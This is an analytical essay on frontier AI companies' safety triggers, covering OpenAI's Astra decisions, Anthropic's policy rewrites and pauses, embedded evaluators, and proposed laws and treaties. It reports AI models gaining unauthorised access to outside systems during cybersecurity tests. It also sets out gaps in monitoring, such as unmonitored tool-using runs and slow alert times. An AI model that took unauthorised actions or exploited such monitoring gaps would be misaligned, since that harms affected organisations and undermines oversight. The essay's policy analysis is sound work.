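OpenAI can reasonably argue that the duty to halt never applied, because Astra was never both officially Critical and without adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach that level, but it does not clearly require a halt in cases of doubt. By the time OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September, it had restarted the large run and judged its safeguards sufficient.

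The defence depends on the order of events, which the company controlled. A developer can always avoid the halt by finishing its safeguards before it makes the formal finding. OpenAI also decides what counts as a Critical standard, so it can end a halt by writing one. OpenAI wrote the framework expecting to update it before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described a revision as future work. However, its August announcements set out specific controls, which a lenient reader could accept as the missing standard.

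OpenAI fulfilled its duty to add safeguards during development, but only partly fulfilled its duty to halt. Its partial pause was still more than any government required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The company also devoted computing power to safeguards, estimating that monitoring alone used roughly 20 percent as much as the activity being monitored.

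### A model is least restrained while it is being tested

The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in the basic design of these frameworks. Testers remove a model's safeguards to learn what an attacker could do with it, and they do this before anyone knows how capable the model is. The model can therefore be at its most dangerous while the company is still assessing the risk.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. After further tests, the company concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. It had also concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Some other runs in which models used tools were not monitored. OpenAI had based its protections on its estimate of the danger,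 so they were missing where it underestimated the danger.

Anthropic had similar failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Those models, too, were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

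The frameworks' thresholds gave little protection here. OpenAI was already treating its leading models as High for cybersecurity. At that level, the 2025 framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model in "large-scale internal deployment", but the phrase leaves it unclear whether a test involving many agents counts.

One remedy is to base containment on what a model is allowed to do, regardless of its test scores. OpenAI partly adopted this after the incident by requiring stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. Its expanded monitoring still depends on capability, because OpenAI requires it only for training and tests with tools that involve models at least as capable as Sol. If OpenAI underestimates a model, that model could again go unmonitored.

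The monitoring is also slow enough that an agent could do a lot before anyone stops it. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work.

### Who checks the companies?

Outside testing usually supplements a company's own evaluations, which is how OpenAI describes it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in independent evaluators if it decides a model needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. It can also control what they publish. When METR evaluated Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before METR could release them (METR, 2026).

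Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason will disappear as the models improve. The reviewers put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

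The reviewers based this review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto may still make reviewers cautious, although the criticism in this case was blunt.

METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had given METR extensive private data for the review, but the company's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, which left less evidence to settle the question. METR could publish its doubts but had no power to declare that the threshold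 had been crossed.

Outside review can also help before the reviewers reach any conclusion. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts to share with METR, after its own search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In autumn 2026 both companies agreed to let assessors work inside them. Anthropic promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, with no right to veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company signed agreements with four organisations, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

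- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it may publicly explain the limits placed on its work.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans to test the monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests of alignment, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
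- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though they can ask to speak to others. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships.

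The terms protect unfavourable findings to some extent. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

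Assessors inside a company can examine earlier stages of development than outside testers usually see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. But the four announced assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and none has an outsider decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

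This omission matters most for AI self-improvement. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations had tested its biology and cybersecurity abilities, but critics pointed out that none had evaluated self-improvement. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is also hard to apply. A model reaches it by becoming a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which the framework has no test, or by speeding up progress to five times its 2024 pace for "several months".

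If "several" means six, OpenAI would make as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace before it had to act on the second condition. The first condition could apply sooner, but only if OpenAI decided it had been met. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside group can examine this capability when a developer shares enough data, and OpenAI could ask an outside group to do the same.

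## Why have AI companies rewritten their triggers?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It then paused some training that summer and postponed its next large training run in November, although its policy required neither. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise its framework, 11 days after announcing that Astra might have reached the top level for cybersecurity.

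### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic opened the older text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that the company would stop if the safeguards were not ready. The sentence is missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Two researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, compared the versions in detail (Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The main changes were these:

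| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | An implied promise to pause | No such promise |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, close to the higher of the two |
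| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do, and the two can differ widely. If a model could help an expert team make a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses. For the industry, it recommends security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop thieves working for a state, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself.

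Williams and Freund stress that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. But it weakened its commitments covering future, more capable models, including its promise to pause, before that promise had been tested.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with a reference to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had no formal threshold. It gave no reason. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer expected these risks to lead to catastrophe. Five months later, incidents in cybersecurity tests led to the company's summer pause.

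### A threshold that kept moving

The timing of one change looks especially bad. Under version 2.2, a model crossed the lower research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective, and two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

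Anthropic had already stopped relying on that judgment alone. It had promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new Risk Reports extend that practice. But Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that a danger is high and still defend going ahead.

The remaining threshold was a model's ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified in April that this meant doubling the pace of progress itself, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives an example. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

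The July version also settled how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI tools has slowed to half its old pace, and the tools double it again. AI then accounts for half of all progress, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect a runaway one. That makes sense if the worry is self-improvement that feeds on itself, but it also lets a company become heavily dependent on AI researchers before this part of the trigger is met. The trigger can also be met in the extreme case where models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

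Not every amendment loosened the policy. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The required ability looks higher, since a model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists instead of only giving significant help. But the required harm is lower, because damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, while the February text required damage "far beyond" that. The new wording also compares the model's help with what the best AI of 2023 could offer, so the standard does not rise as people get used to better models.

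Older amendments tended to relax a requirement around the time it began to constrain the company. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In the same revision, it dropped the sixfold safety buffer that its first policy had included, because it could not predict capabilities well enough to maintain one. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published a technical reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good, such as that rushed tests are of little use.

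### How the escape clause became the starting point

Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause in case rivals behaved badly, and its conditions became easier to meet. The table also shows OpenAI's version for comparison.

| Policy | What rivals have to do | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Create an "extreme emergency", for example by developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | It may loosen its restrictions |
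| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass one of its thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, and must invest in urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if overall risk does not meaningfully rise and it stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All show convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk from their most capable models | It must match their safeguards, and delay its own models until it does |

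Only a bad actor could trigger the 2023 clause, but under the 2024 clause an ordinary competitor rushing ahead was enough. Both versions started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them. As Williams and Freund point out, under version 3.0 Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if other companies raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

This matters most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2024 clause, a company unsure whether a rival had equivalent safeguards had no clear ground for lowering its own, but under the 2026 text, the same uncertainty means the duty to match the rival's safeguards is never triggered. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

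A second duty to delay applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Neither duty covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one serious rival has weak or unknown safeguards. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". OpenAI's current clause is stricter on paper than Anthropic's, but OpenAI is about to revise its whole framework and could revise the clause too.

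### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's first reason is competition. It argues in version 3.0 that if one developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has force, but it was a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation had not yet arisen. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, which is Anthropic's own judgment.

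The second reason, which has better evidence, is that it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not show that the risk was low or that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but an uncertain crossing persuaded few. Still, this ambiguity better explains why a company would change how it measures a threshold than why it would weaken what crossing one requires, because Anthropic had handled doubtful cases well in 2025 by applying the safeguards anyway.

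It could do so because ASL-3 was practical to meet, but the higher levels might not have been. RAND describes its top security standard, level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point in its favour, since a quiet redefinition would have attracted much less criticism.

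The third reason is that a costly consequence discourages a company from declaring a threshold crossed. A company that cares only about money declares a crossing when doing so costs less than the cost of being caught staying silent multiplied by the chance of being caught. In a hypothetical case where a pause costs $5 billion, exposure costs $10 billion and the chance of exposure is 30 percent, silence costs $3 billion on average, so the company says nothing. It doesn't have to lie, because when tests are ambiguous, people can sincerely believe that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

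The company would declare that it had crossed the threshold if the cost of declaring fell to $1 billion, but that would leave little restraint. It would also declare if the chance of exposure rose to 60 percent, and this change would keep the pause. Anthropic's rewrite lowered the cost of declaring, while its later agreement to admit METR's staff raised the chance of exposure.

Later events fit this account fairly well. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called exceeding that factor plausible in the private version, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told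 investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Anthropic declared a threshold crossed once the declaration no longer implied a pause. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have called for security against theft by states, or a halt until that security was ready. Under version 3.4, such a finding calls for work on published safety goals and, if the company heavily redacts a Risk Report, an outside review. Other pressures could also explain the announcement, since outsiders had just published their doubts and a company about to sell shares is legally exposed if it misleads buyers.

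### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who chose an employer because it had promised to stop cannot easily reverse that choice.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund are more critical because Anthropic did not correct that impression. The policy's opening line calls it a public commitment, so a footnote reserving the right to retreat from it is a weak defence.

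Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, moved from a rather negative view of Anthropic's rewrite to a more positive one. They compared three options. Anthropic could honor its promise to pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company.

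They still worried that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other developers may cite the rewrite when they weaken their own policies, without becoming more transparent in return. They also wrote that if competition is really the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation, as its chief executive has since done.

Their preference depends on a prediction that Anthropic would not have kept its word. If that is right, openness is better than pretence. But a promise can influence a company before the company has to act on it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky lists this influence among the original aims of such policies, and Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests. The non-binding goals can have some of the same effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*,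 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early. However, it had chosen that goal itself and was moderately confident of reaching it.

The deeper worry is that developers loosen a standard each time a model reaches it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If both predictions are right, the thresholds add little to the judgment of the people in charge.

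One proposed remedy is a "retroactive" if-then commitment. A developer asks what safeguards people would have demanded some years ago for today's abilities, before anyone had grown used to them or stood to profit from them, and then adopts those safeguards. For Anthropic, this would mean judging a 2026 model by the research thresholds of 2025, including the affirmative case.

The idea removes the advantage of rewriting a rule at the last moment, but old rules can be wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level specified, did not justify them. The idea also requires someone to choose a year and guess what people would have written then. A narrower version may work better, in which the old text stays in force for any model already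 in training and a developer that wants to depart from it has to publish its reasons. The fixed 2023 baseline in the biological threshold is a small step in this direction.

### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic's first pause since dropping the promise came after its models took unauthorised actions during tests in July 2026. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

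On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents them as voluntary and unilateral. Some news reports ran them together, but there were three separate restraints:

- **Held releases.** Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).
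- **A later training run.** It moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. The extra time is for protecting the weights and improving alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work.
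- **A 14-day wait.** After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for two weeks in research aimed at improving later models. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen it.

Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the training delay. That makes it unlike the summer pause and most of the restraints in OpenAI's handling of Astra.

The 14-day wait is the mildest of the three. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them 20 percent faster (a made-up figure for illustration), they would lose 14 × (1 − 1/1.2), or about 2.3 days of progress, in two weeks without it. They would lose 15 days in a 90-day wait. The 14-day wait gives staff time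 to examine a model before it helps build its successor, but barely slows the research.

The training delay is a greater sacrifice, and it complicates Anthropic's case for the February rewrite. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic accepted the delay alone, which suggests that it could have kept a binding promise to delay for a modest period. Its defenders can answer that by November a company that slowed down had less reason than in February to expect the others to speed up, because OpenAI had paused some of its own work in August and the leading companies had signed a joint letter on pacing AI development.

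A voluntary pause can also respond to dangers that nobody wrote into a threshold, an advantage over the old policy. But the company alone decides how long the pause lasts. Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, and it has not said publicly what would satisfy it. Outsiders may learn that the training run has started, but they will have no agreed standard for judging whether it should have.

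## Would triggers shared by companies or states hold better?

When Amodei announced Anthropic's delays on 30 November 2026, he outlined a law that would place similar duties on its competitors. OpenAI published a proposal for common limits the same day. A shared trigger would answer the companies' main argument for loosening their own triggers, that a careful developer falls behind. But each party would have to know when the others had reached the trigger, and in 1938 Britain, France and the United States could not establish whether Japan's battleships had done so.

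### What fires each trigger?

Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The last two would create capability triggers. They build on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), in which Amodei asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

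OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made a similar request that month in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory federal rules based on capability, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* then proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

Two other proposals would bind states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) sets out a "conditional AI safety treaty". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task,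 until developers can build it safely.

| Proposal | What fires the trigger | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | The company cannot use it to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days | An agency, which could lengthen the wait |
| Amodei's pauses | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | The government can block its training or release | The government, by a defined procedure |
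| OpenAI's common limits | A model reaches one of a series of thresholds | The developer must show adequate safeguards before going further | Not specified |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | A training run exceeds a compute threshold | Auditors examine the model, its security and the company's governance, and can order a pause | A network of national AI safety institutes |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A training run exceeds 10<sup>22</sup> or 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Above the lower figure it needs approval and monitoring, and above the higher one it is illegal | A coalition led by the United States and China |

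The duties reported so far under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, depend on dates rather than capabilities. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Those auditors could one day help apply a capability trigger if the signatories adopted one.

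The waiting period needs less judgment than the other capability triggers because it depends mostly on the calendar. But an official must still decide which models are "significantly" more capable. Suppose the threshold were a 20 percent gain on an agreed test. A company could make five successive improvements of 10 percent, reach a total gain of 61 percent, and never have to wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

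Even a strict version would gain limited time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates had wide ranges.

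Using the power to block models would require much more judgment. Amodei wants a defined procedure so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. When officials forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, critics accused them of making that kind of decision. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes under any procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

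### A limit that rises with safety

OpenAI wants its limits to rise as confidence in safety grows and as people's own abilities improve. Altman and Greg Brockman, who signed the proposal, want AI companies to agree on the limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the company specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass the check.

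The design resembles the American plan of 1960 to lower the limit on nuclear tests as detection improved. Both plans use better monitoring as the trigger without specifying how much better it has to be. But nuclear powers could go on testing while they put off a decision, whereas an AI developer would have to stay below the limit until it could show that it was able to monitor its model. That gives developers a reason to improve monitoring, but also to argue for an easy test of whether their monitoring is good enough.

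OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure of progress. It shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would score 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better.

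Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms, because it measures the model instead of the resources used to train it. However, a model can get a misleadingly good score if its training data included the test text. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse at predicting text than small language models. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, which will have to provide most of the evidence about a model's capabilities.

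Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This fairly describes what a company would have to do today, since nobody could yet break the rule, but the idea would have some force once the companies agreed on a number and a test.

### Would these triggers fire too late?

Amodei's pauses and OpenAI's limits both let development continue until a model becomes dangerous enough to need a convincing safety argument. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to braking only when a car nears a cliff, though the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. Thieves might also steal a company's methods before it had built any model that the rule would block.

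Westover's deeper objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could go on taking risks with official approval. The rule would also discourage companies from running the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour. Westover's lesser worry is that it might hold development back for too long.

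An alternative is to restrain research immediately, without waiting for a finding about any model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, that auditors check the figures, and that research on making models more capable take no more than 15 percent, down from 64 percent in their illustration. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid self-improvement, by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates a cap as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better, and describes combining them as ideal.

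A cap on capabilities research avoids disputes about what a model can do, but people would still disagree about which research counts toward the cap. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful, and a company close to its limit would call that work safety research.

Other critics think the common standard would be too low. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a floor that states can exceed, but calls even Anthropic's standard woefully inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful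 AI first and because he believes developers can make it safe. Much of the dispute is therefore about how hard it is to make AI safe, and choosing a different trigger would not resolve it.

### A ban with a condition for release

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would, from the outset, ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is less than some existing models used. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using the models they already have.

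To support the first limit, a second would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone cheating would have to link many hidden sites to train a banned model quickly.

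The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these would let developers build more capable models below the cap. Enforcing this restriction would be much harder than counting chips, because researchers can devise a better algorithm without a warehouse or power station that inspectors could find. Inspectors would have to rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers.

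Evidence of safety would loosen this treaty. The proposed conditions for loosening it include a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages.

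### When should an agreement loosen?

A country deciding whether to join an agreement would want to know how its restrictions might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents for this in eight sets of agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None contains specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their provisions mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its goal. The Iran nuclear deal, which the survey did not cover, came closer, since a finding by inspectors could have ended some of its restrictions early.

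Finke proposes four tests for a condition that would loosen an AI agreement:

- **Accuracy:** it is met only when the risks have really fallen, even though companies will work to satisfy it on paper and opponents may try to keep it unmet.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about the risks has a plausible way out.
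- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked before.

Finke would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ratings are qualitative judgments:

| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
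| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The rating for an absence of incidents seems too high, because Finke calls a lack of incidents only weak evidence of safety and notes that someone could stage one to prolong the restrictions.

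Preparedness, meaning safety research and society's readiness for advanced AI, would be hard to write into a treaty because early tests can overstate it. In one experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public as a challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too soon.

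Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement to give a new organisation time to work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Extraordinary events would also allow a party to leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builder has taken to complete a frontier data centre.

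The agreement's weak point is that it would lapse if the parties couldn't agree, so a state that wanted its freedom back could end it by continuing to object. New START ended this way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1995 conference could decide only how long to extend the treaty, not whether to. A similar rule would suit an AI agreement better, though fewer states might sign it.

Five years is also a long time for a compute cap to stay fixed. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 180 in five years. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could then match one that takes 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> today. Finke accepts that a cap on training compute would only slow progress. Restricting research, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would slow the fall in required compute but would require much more intrusive checks.

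### Can a rival check without learning too much?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman would expect trouble with those checks. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. If no level of monitoring does both, a deal is impossible, and both sides may go on arming even though each would prefer a verified limit. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

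How much an AI inspection exposes depends on what the inspectors measure. Counting chips and metering electricity reveals the size of a country's computing base, which intelligence agencies can partly estimate anyway. Monitoring how the chips are used reveals more about a company's methods.

Testing a model's abilities can reveal information useful for attacks, such as the two unreported software flaws that Astra found during OpenAI's tests. A rival government that saw the full results could exploit such flaws. Giving inspectors access to the weights would be even riskier because, unlike a missile, the weights could be copied during an inspection, and the inspector would then have the capability too.

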